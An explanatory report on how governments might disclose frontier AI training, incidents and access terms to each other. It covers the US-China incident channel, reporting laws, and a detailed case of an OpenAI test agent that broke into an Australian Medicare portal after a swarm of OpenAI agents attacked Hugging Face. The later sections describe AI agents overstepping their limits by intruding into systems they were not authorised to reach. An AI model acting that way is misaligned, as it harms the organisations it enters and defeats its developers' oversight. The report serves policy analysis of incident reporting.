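# Disclosure between states about frontier AI training, incidents and access terms, where nobody can enforce it

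## What states could tell each other about frontier AI, and what it means to have no enforcement

Frontier AI commonly means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. US and Chinese companies develop almost all of them, according to a preliminary report published on 1 July 2026 by the United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI. The panel also cited estimates, relayed in dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Most governments therefore learn about frontier AI second-hand, from company publications, the press, their own intelligence services or another government that chooses to share information.

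Disclosure between states means that one government tells another, or an international body, what AI systems developers on its territory are training, what has gone wrong with those systems, or on what terms models and chips go abroad. No international body can compel a government to disclose this information.

A government that gets no answer about another country's AI development has to guess. Suppose officials hear a rumour that a rival's leading company has begun a very large training run, the computation that produces or substantially improves a model. If they overestimate it, they may press their own developers into cutting safety testing to close a gap that does not exist, and if they underestimate it, they may leave banks and hospitals unprepared for what the finished model can do. Failures are no easier to guess at, and engineers in one country may be weeks away from repeating an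 accident they do not know has already happened in another.

Policymakers need scientific evidence, but the UN panel warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the time to act has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Early word from the country where a problem first appeared could shorten that delay. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives three reasons researchers want agreements between states as well as national rules: the hardware supply chain is global, so checking compliance takes cooperation; harm from AI crosses borders; and states that compete without any agreement may neglect safety. Disclosure could reduce this last danger to the extent that false beliefs about the other side's progress drive the competition.

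### Incidents, development and access terms

States might disclose information about frontier AI training, incidents and access terms. These three kinds of information differ in who knows it first, who wants to know it, and what a state would lose by sharing it.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts outside its authorisation. The developer usually knows first because it holds the system's logs, although a victim may notice the damage earlier. The state where the harm occurred wants the facts, and so does any state whose hospitals or ministries run the same model. Rival developers also have an interest in them, because they train their systems in similar ways. The UN panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) will not violate instructions, and dpa-AFX reported that the panel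 also found such violations are accumulating.

Useful incident reports are also dangerous to share. A report that explains how an agent left its test environment also describes a security weakness, and until someone fixes it, the report is close to a set of instructions for exploiting it. The report may also reveal how capable the system is. Disclosure may expose the company to lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, and embarrass its government, so both have reasons to wait until they understand the event better. By then the warning may have lost most of its value.

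Information about development covers training runs, the capabilities of the resulting models and how a company uses a model internally before any outsider sees it. Often only the company has this information, and its own government may know no more than the public unless domestic law requires the company to report. Such laws often apply above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Scholefield and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP, and that an executive order of the Biden administration imposed reporting duties above 10²⁶. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which shows how quickly a government can lose access to information it might have shared with other states.

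Computing power is easy to report because it comes from physical chips in a concentrated supply chain, which people can count. Capability is harder to report because the tests are immature. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift results considerably, and they cite the UK's AI Security Institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A government could therefore mislead another state even if it honestly passed on an honest company's test results.

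Rival states want development information most, and for the same reason its holders are least willing to share it. The date and size of a training run help a competitor estimate how far ahead or behind it is. Details of method could save it months of work, and they are also trade secrets. Disclosure meant to calm a race could also quicken it, because a rival that learns it is behind may speed up. How much of this risk remains when a government reports only that a run above a certain size will take place is a matter of judgement, and no state has publicly tested this with a frontier model.

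Access terms are the conditions on which one state or its companies supply models, chips or computing capacity to another, including who gets what, which safeguards apply and when the supplier can withdraw access. The supplier and the customer both know the terms, as does any government that licenses the export or signs the agreement itself, so they are harder to keep entirely secret than a training run. Other customers want to see the terms to compare offers, and competing suppliers want to see them so they can match them. Disclosure can therefore weaken the supplier's bargaining position with every later customer, and a detailed account of the safeguards could help someone get around them.

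Access terms may be the most pressing of these subjects for the many governments that will never host a frontier developer. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reported the UN panel's finding that developing countries often depend on technologies they cannot build, inspect or audit. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the first UN dialogue on AI governance. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building is broader than the terms of a chip contract, but the ranking is a reason to doubt that every government wants incident reports most.

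Information about frontier AI normally has to pass from a company to its own government, and then from that government to another. A government can pass on only what it knows, so a promise between states to report training runs is worth little where there is no domestic rule under which the government learns of them.

### Notification, reciprocal exchange and remedies

One way states can arrange disclosure is through notification, where a state undertakes to tell another state, or an international body, when a defined event occurs or is planned. To work, the undertaking has to specify what counts as the event, who must be told, how soon, and what the message must contain. The sender has to notify even if the recipient has nothing to report in return. The weak point is the definition of the event, because the sender is the first to decide whether it has happened. If the trigger is "serious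 harm", for example, a government can delay notification by judging that the harm is not yet serious.

In a reciprocal exchange, each side discloses only as long as the other does. Two governments might, for instance, swap summaries of serious incidents every three months. Each has a reason to keep sending them, because a government that stops sending will soon stop receiving. This suits states with comparable information to offer. A country without a frontier developer has no training runs to report, but it may have evidence of how foreign models misbehave on its own networks, which a developer's home state would want. Reciprocity is also fragile. If one government wrongly suspects the other of holding back, it may stop disclosing, and the other will then have good reason to do the same.

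A remedy is anything the other parties may do after a missing, late or false disclosure. They can ask for an explanation, complain in public, withhold their own information or suspend some other form of cooperation, and under a treaty they may also have legal countermeasures. They can use these remedies only if they notice the failure, which they cannot do if the only evidence of an incident sits on a company's servers. Remedies therefore depend on independent detection, which is learning of an event through channels the reporting state does not control.

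Disclosure is more modest than verification or a limit on development. If one state tells another that a company on its territory will start a training run of a given size in March, it has disclosed the run. Verification begins when the second state checks whether the message is true and complete, perhaps by examining chip records or sending inspectors. A limit would cap the run's size or forbid it altogether. A state can disclose everything and still train whatever it likes. Diplomats call an agreed step like this a confidence-building measure when its purpose is to reduce fear and misreading without restricting what states may do.

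Proposals for AI treaties often ask for all of this together. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a compute threshold, audits of models above it, and an international network of AI safety institutes with authority to pause development if the risk is unacceptable. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that included a call for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). The nuclear model includes both limits and inspectors. Disclosure alone gives much less assurance, but governments may agree to it sooner because they would have to give up much less.

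### Binding duties without a court or an inspector

A duty to notify other states can be legally binding even when nobody has the power to enforce it. Inside a country, mandatory reporting is usually enforceable. If a company ignores a reporting law, a regulator can fine it and a court can order it to comply. A treaty also binds the states that have joined it, and a state that breaks it commits a legal wrong. But the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and few treaties give inspectors a right of entry.

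Governments can also make politically binding promises, which are official but not intended as law, such as a joint statement after a summit. A government that breaks such a promise commits no legal wrong, though others may trust it less. Ministers can agree a political promise in weeks, usually without a vote in parliament, and can revise it as the technology changes. A new government can also drop it more easily than a treaty. A treaty takes longer to agree, but it tends to outlast the people who negotiated it and gives the other parties a legal ground for complaint.

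Even where nobody can enforce disclosure between states, a government that has promised to report incidents abroad can require its companies, under threat of fines, to report them to a ministry first. Ordinary law then covers the companies' reports to the ministry, but whether the government passes them on to other states still depends on its willingness.

### The multilateral instruments at the end of 2026

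Only one treaty open to states in several regions deals specifically with AI. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. Albania became the twenty-first signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The others include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. A state must ratify the treaty, not just sign it, to become a party. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and in September Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported that no other signatory had done so.

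The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. Even if four more signatories had ratified before the end of September, it could not have entered into force before 1 January 2027.

The convention comes closest to a duty of disclosure between states in Article 25(2), under which parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, but the drafters did not apply that exclusion to Article 25(2), and they expressly included risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. An alarming result in a company's laboratory could therefore,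 on paper, fall within the article.

The words "as appropriate" make this commitment much weaker. The text does not specify which events require an exchange, when it must happen or what it must contain, so a party that stays silent can nearly always claim that an exchange was not appropriate. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, a category that a government could stretch to include much of frontier AI. Parties must also report periodically to a conference of all the parties, the first time within two years of joining, but on the measures they have taken to apply the convention and not on particular models or events. If two parties disagree, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice.

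Companies hold most of the information, so it matters how an agreement treats them. The Council of Europe's AI convention lets each party choose. According to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*), the European Union will apply the convention's principles to companies through its AI Act, while Ukraine has declared only that it will take "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. China took no part in the drafting and can join only by invitation, after the convention has entered into force.

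The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio summarised, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty in form that so far works mainly as a signal. He thinks it still has substance, because signatories must already refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose. Governments have already earned some credit by signing, and ratification would set up a conference of parties to interpret the text and follow its implementation. Portfolio suggests that many governments are wary of accepting this while their competitors hold back.

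Under the reporting framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, organisations that build and use AI, not states, report their practices for managing risk. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the framework. It began in February 2025, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* counted 19 organisations in the first round. A second version followed in June 2026, and the OECD (2026) invites participants to update their reports every year. Participation is voluntary. Because the OECD publishes the answers in full, a company would be unlikely to describe a security hole that it had not yet closed.

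The UN has created two AI bodies, and neither collects notifications. Its scientific panel's role is scientific, not regulatory, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, and the panel should publish a fuller report in 2027. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, objects that questions such as how states should build computing capacity are political whatever the panel's mandate. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, lets every government take part in discussions as an equal. By November, new co-chairs were preparing a second meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

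None of these instruments requires one state to notify another of a frontier training run, an incident or the terms of a supply agreement. Governments that want such information have had to look for it through smaller arrangements, such as the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026.

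## The US-China channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials held a single round of government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and published no agreement. The present arrangement began two years later with President Trump's state visit to Beijing. A few days after the visit, China's foreign ministry confirmed that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (SCMP, 2026). Officials planned the talks for September, shortly before Xi's return visit to Washington, according to a Reuters report relayed in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They would be the first talks on AI between the two governments under the Trump administration.

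Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, in New York shortly before the summit. Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that bear on national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). He suggested that later discussions could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (listed in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the AI talks were part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Economic negotiators therefore worked on the channel first, although finance ministries are rarely the first to learn of an accident in a developer's test environment.

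Trump sounded uninterested in public, writing on the morning of 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. On the afternoon of 25 September, an article for the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), still described the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its text that night.

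### Two governments, two texts

The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September in Washington, and the Chinese government published its own text on the 26th. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reprinted the AI passages from both.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | agreed "on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
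| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | agreed to establish one "for AI incidents" |

In the American version the dialogue already exists, while in the Chinese version the governments have agreed to create it. Both governments referred to a "next exchange", so both counted the September talks as an earlier one. A meeting in October would have satisfied the White House's wording but not China's. Both wrote that they had agreed to establish the channel itself, and neither claimed that it was working. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House gave no starting date.

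"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*), and the Chinese text kept the ordinary term for AI. Outside the administration, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with a lesser system could therefore argue that it was not an "SI incident". This is unlikely to cause trouble while both governments treat the words as synonyms, but a later administration might distinguish between them.

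The leaders kept military communications separate from the AI channel, agreeing that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The report also described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. Neither government has explained which route officials should use if a military AI system causes an incident.

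### November: a speech, a summit and "joint guardrails"

On 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. He also described the channel more precisely than either September text had, as a direct way of alerting each other to serious incidents. "Alerting" suggests that the side that first learns of an incident tells the other, whereas governments could use a "communication channel" just to ask questions. The alerts would cover only "serious" incidents, a term Bessent did not define. More than six weeks after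 the summit, he still spoke of a channel the two sides had agreed to establish.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They agreed to map out an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry gave no details or timeline for the plan. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI to guard against safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but the Chinese account included no new terms for the incident channel.

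Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting. The next day he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". These statements are hard to reconcile, though Trump may object to rules made by many countries and accept a bargain between two. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no further details of what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply them. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. An incident channel would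 fit that aim, because it limits neither side's development.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the two presidents talked about AI there. But neither KJZZ's account of the trip nor a report the following week by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, mentions a session between officials. The presidents' conversation could count as the "next exchange" under both September texts, since neither government had specified who would attend or what they would produce. Trump and Xi expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which gave their officials another date by which to settle the missing terms.

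### Human control of military decisions, an unwritten term

On 20 November, Bessent told the television broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents wanted people to stay involved in military decisions made by AI. This was the most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting, but VOA reported that the governments did not include it in any written statement after the talks. Bessent's words are therefore the main evidence of what they agreed.

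He worded the commitment in several ways in one interview, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He then said that both sides agreed no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. These commitments differ a good deal in practice. Suppose a general orders an offensive and software then selects each target without further approval. The last wording permits this because a human was involved in launching the operation, while the first appears to forbid it. A ship's defences that fire on incoming missiles automatically would also break the first wording, but they may not count as a "major" action under the second.

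"Involved" is just as vague. It could mean that an officer approves every strike, that an officer watches and can intervene, or that someone wrote the rules months earlier. China may also understand the agreement differently. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That sentence, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints next to Bessent's, contains nothing about military operations.

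Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions humans must make. He also said there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or escalate a war. Armed forces will need such definitions soon. On 30 September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, whose officers would have to base their orders on a remark made on television. If one government later accused the other of breaking the understanding, they would have no shared text to consult.

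The incident channel is better off in this respect because both governments have published a promise to establish it, in nearly the same words, and either can quote the other's text. These promises are politically binding at most, and each government can hold the other only to what is in them.

### What the published promise leaves out

Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Without a defined trigger, neither government breaches its commitment by staying silent. The governments also set no deadline for sharing information. If an agent is copying itself from one network to another, a warning within hours could protect the next victim, but a government could wait until newspapers reported the incident and still meet its commitment.

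The September texts also don't specify what a message must contain, so one line saying that something had happened would be enough. A useful warning would name the model and the systems it reached, describe the technical traces others could use to recognise it, and state whether the developer had stopped it.

The White House also did not name the agencies that would run the channel, as Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) noted. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, had earlier told VOA that the work would probably need dedicated technical staff, whom the governments could place in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. A duty officer at a foreign ministry can receive a message at any hour, but probably could not judge whether an extract from a system log shows a minor problem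 or an emergency.

Triolo also thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A warning could reveal an unrepaired weakness, which would interest the recipient's intelligence services. The published texts contain no rule on who may see a warning or what they may do with it. Without such a rule, a cautious sender would remove the technical details, which the recipient needs most.

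They also do not require either government to answer. If Chinese officials saw an attack coming from American servers and asked about it, the US government would not have to reply or even confirm that it had received the question. Requiring each side to acknowledge a message within a few hours would be among the easiest improvements, since an acknowledgment reveals nothing about the incident.

### Which events should trigger a message

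Analysts have proposed several ways to define the event. Triolo thinks one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that disables a hospital.

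If an American company's agent left its test environment, entered the network of a Chinese shipping firm and copied some files without breaking anything, Washington would report the intrusion under Triolo's trigger as soon as it knew. Under Chan's, it could wait to see whether serious harm followed, and perhaps never report it. Triolo's trigger gives earlier warning and relies less on judgement. It would also cover incidents like the break-in by OpenAI agents at the software platform Hugging Face, which VOA cited as an example of the danger. But it could produce many messages about trivial events, and officials might stop reading them. A threshold of serious harm would produce fewer messages, but the sender would decide what is serious.

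Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Accidents during research could teach the other country most about what its own laboratories might soon face, but they would also be the easiest to keep secret, because their effects may never reach beyond the developer's building. A government that ordered an attack will not report it, so the channel would mostly help with attacks by criminals or other private groups. Sisson adds that the leaders of both countries should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command and control, or infrastructure of similar importance.

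The two governments could combine these ideas by listing events that always require a message and applying a short test to the rest. International health rules already give officials such a test for deciding whether to report an outbreak, and missile notification agreements name a launch as an event that requires notice. Triolo says each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. He says the two would then have to agree on the threshold for telling each other.

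### How much a bare channel can do

A channel without thresholds is still useful when the other side has already noticed something. Suppose engineers in China trace an intrusion at a power company to servers in the United States. They may take it for an attack by the US government. Washington would then have a strong reason to explain quickly that a company's AI agent had escaped from a test, even if no rule required it. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful in tense periods, and Berkowitz reported that some have compared it to the Cold War's "red telephone". Nobody can list in advance all the ways an AI agent might fail, and officials would have nobody to call during a long negotiation over definitions. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy use their title to urge Washington and Beijing to form a habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

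A channel without agreed reporting terms is of little use when only the developer and its government know about an incident. Reporting it would embarrass them and give a rival technical information, while staying silent would break no promise. The other side could not tell whether months without a message meant good luck or concealment. Bessent's remarks to CNBC suggest another problem. He said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and a government that believes this will expect to receive warnings but rarely to send them. Yet both incidents that VOA cited involved OpenAI's agents. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, said of the Shenzhen summit as a whole that Beijing's aim was to drag things out and keep talking. If he is right, the channel's existence could become a reason to delay agreeing on its terms.

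Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still values the dialogue as a confidence-building measure. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would have the two countries start by discussing how each sees the risks and what it can do domestically to reduce them. Sisson also expected no major breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could provide a foundation.

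Their caution makes a full reporting code unlikely soon, but it does not rule out smaller steps. Each side could name an office, promise to acknowledge messages and agree on two or three events that always require a message, without revealing anything about its most advanced models. Roytburg reported that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a more demanding sequence to the UN Security Council in September. He wanted countries to start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alert channel and have announced no verification.

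The United States and China have also kept the channel between themselves. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal, even a fully working channel would have given Australia no warning.

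## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into a website of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government found out in September, and only because OpenAI told it.

OpenAI had set the agent to research public medical spending as part of an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. The agent lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it read public and non-public material, including parts of internal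 program files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

The direct harm was slight. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the agent saw non-public totals and internal file names but no individual's private data, because the portal does not hold any. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

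### How the 84 days passed

OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the break-in, by either country's calendar. The break-in happened at about four or five in the morning of 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September in Canberra, which was 9 September in the United States. The usual figure of 84 days counts from the US date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

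OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). By then the company had gone roughly 54 days without knowing what its agent had done, and it went about another 30 without telling Australia. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the second period.

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in because of another one, at Hugging Face, a US platform where developers share AI models. A large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the platform during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*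 also says that OpenAI and independent researchers took about a week to identify the Hugging Face intrusion. It is unclear when either company first told the US government.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs and found the Medicare intrusion. Hugging Face had detected the attack on its systems independently and disclosed it within days. Services Australia had not noticed the Medicare intrusion in almost two months, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Australia therefore owed its warning partly to Hugging Face, an American company with no connection to Medicare.

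OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, three weeks after the company learned of the breach. The breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relayed reporting by Guardian Australia. Nine days after the meeting, OpenAI wrote to Services Australia through an inbox that members of the public use to report security flaws.

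Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They spent the following Monday and Tuesday confirming the flaw, and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two days later, from the UN General Assembly in New York.

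OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to validate the facts first. Kwon added, in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, that staff had thought of it as a technical matter and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts. Security researchers normally do this when they find a flaw in somebody else's website. The approach was a poor fit here because OpenAI's own software had used the flaw, and Australia needed to know about the intruder as well as the flaw.

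### What Washington knew

The public accounts do not show whether the US government knew of the intrusion before Australia did, or whether it passed on any warning. Albanese said that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Taken literally, that rules out an earlier message from Washington, but he was complaining about OpenAI at the time and would have had good reason not to mention a confidential warning from an ally.

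Either American officials did not know, which would be a failure to collect information, or they knew and failed to tell Australia, even though the two governments routinely share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. A hotline like the one Washington has promised Beijing would help only in the second case.

### From apology to a promised law

Kwon flew to Sydney to appear before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and began with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that he promised OpenAI would in future notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information. He said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, which had already let it alert the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours.

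That is a large improvement on 83 days, but it depends on a company's promise. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged to the inquiry that Australian law let them decide whether to notify, and both said they would welcome a duty to report, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Kwon said a legal framework would set clear expectations, since OpenAI had been trying to invent its own standard.

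On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, whose findings it did not publish. Albanese described mandatory reporting as settled policy, but the recommendation was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and break-ins by agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the published review created no new duty and set no starting date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, with a regulator that can impose significant penalties.

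Another recommendation addresses companies' reluctance to report by suggesting protection for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. It is modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information a company gives them about a cyberattack. The review also asked officials to examine a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by a model. Such an offence would discourage prompt reporting, because a company that fears prosecution will want its lawyers to examine an incident before anybody reports it, which can take about a month. The protection would have to be clear enough to outweigh that fear.

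The Australian Federal Police said no police investigation had begun by November because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. National AI standards due by the end of the year would set out how companies should notify the government, according to the same report, though the length of the reporting period was unclear.

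### Four reporting laws and one break-in

Several jurisdictions already require companies to report AI or cyber incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier AI. The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines. China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures cover cyber incidents whether or not AI caused them.

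| Law | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | In force in August 2026? | Telling foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | State Office of Emergency Services | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No duty; the office may inform the US federal government |
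| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No, takes effect 1 January 2027 | No duty |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | "Serious incident", such as death, serious damage or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; under the code 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since August 2025; the Commission could fine companies from August 2026 | No duty; may share with foreign regulators under confidentiality arrangements |
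| China, incident reporting measures | Cyber incident graded "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators | Cyberspace authorities; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | Yes, since 1 November 2025 | No duty |

OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Medicare intrusion in California, where it has its headquarters. The state's SB 53 covers unreleased models if the developer used enough computation to train them. But the intrusion caused no deaths or injuries, and it fell far short of the law's definition of catastrophe, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Accounts of the Medicare case describe an agent that got past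 an Australian website's defences, not one that deceived OpenAI.

Even if it had, Australia might not have heard any sooner. OpenAI would have had 15 days from 11 August to tell the Office of Emergency Services, making the deadline 26 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. The office could then have informed the US federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The law would not have required the office or the federal government to inform Australia. If New York's law had been in force, its shorter deadline would have expired around 14 August, and OpenAI would have reported to a state financial regulator.

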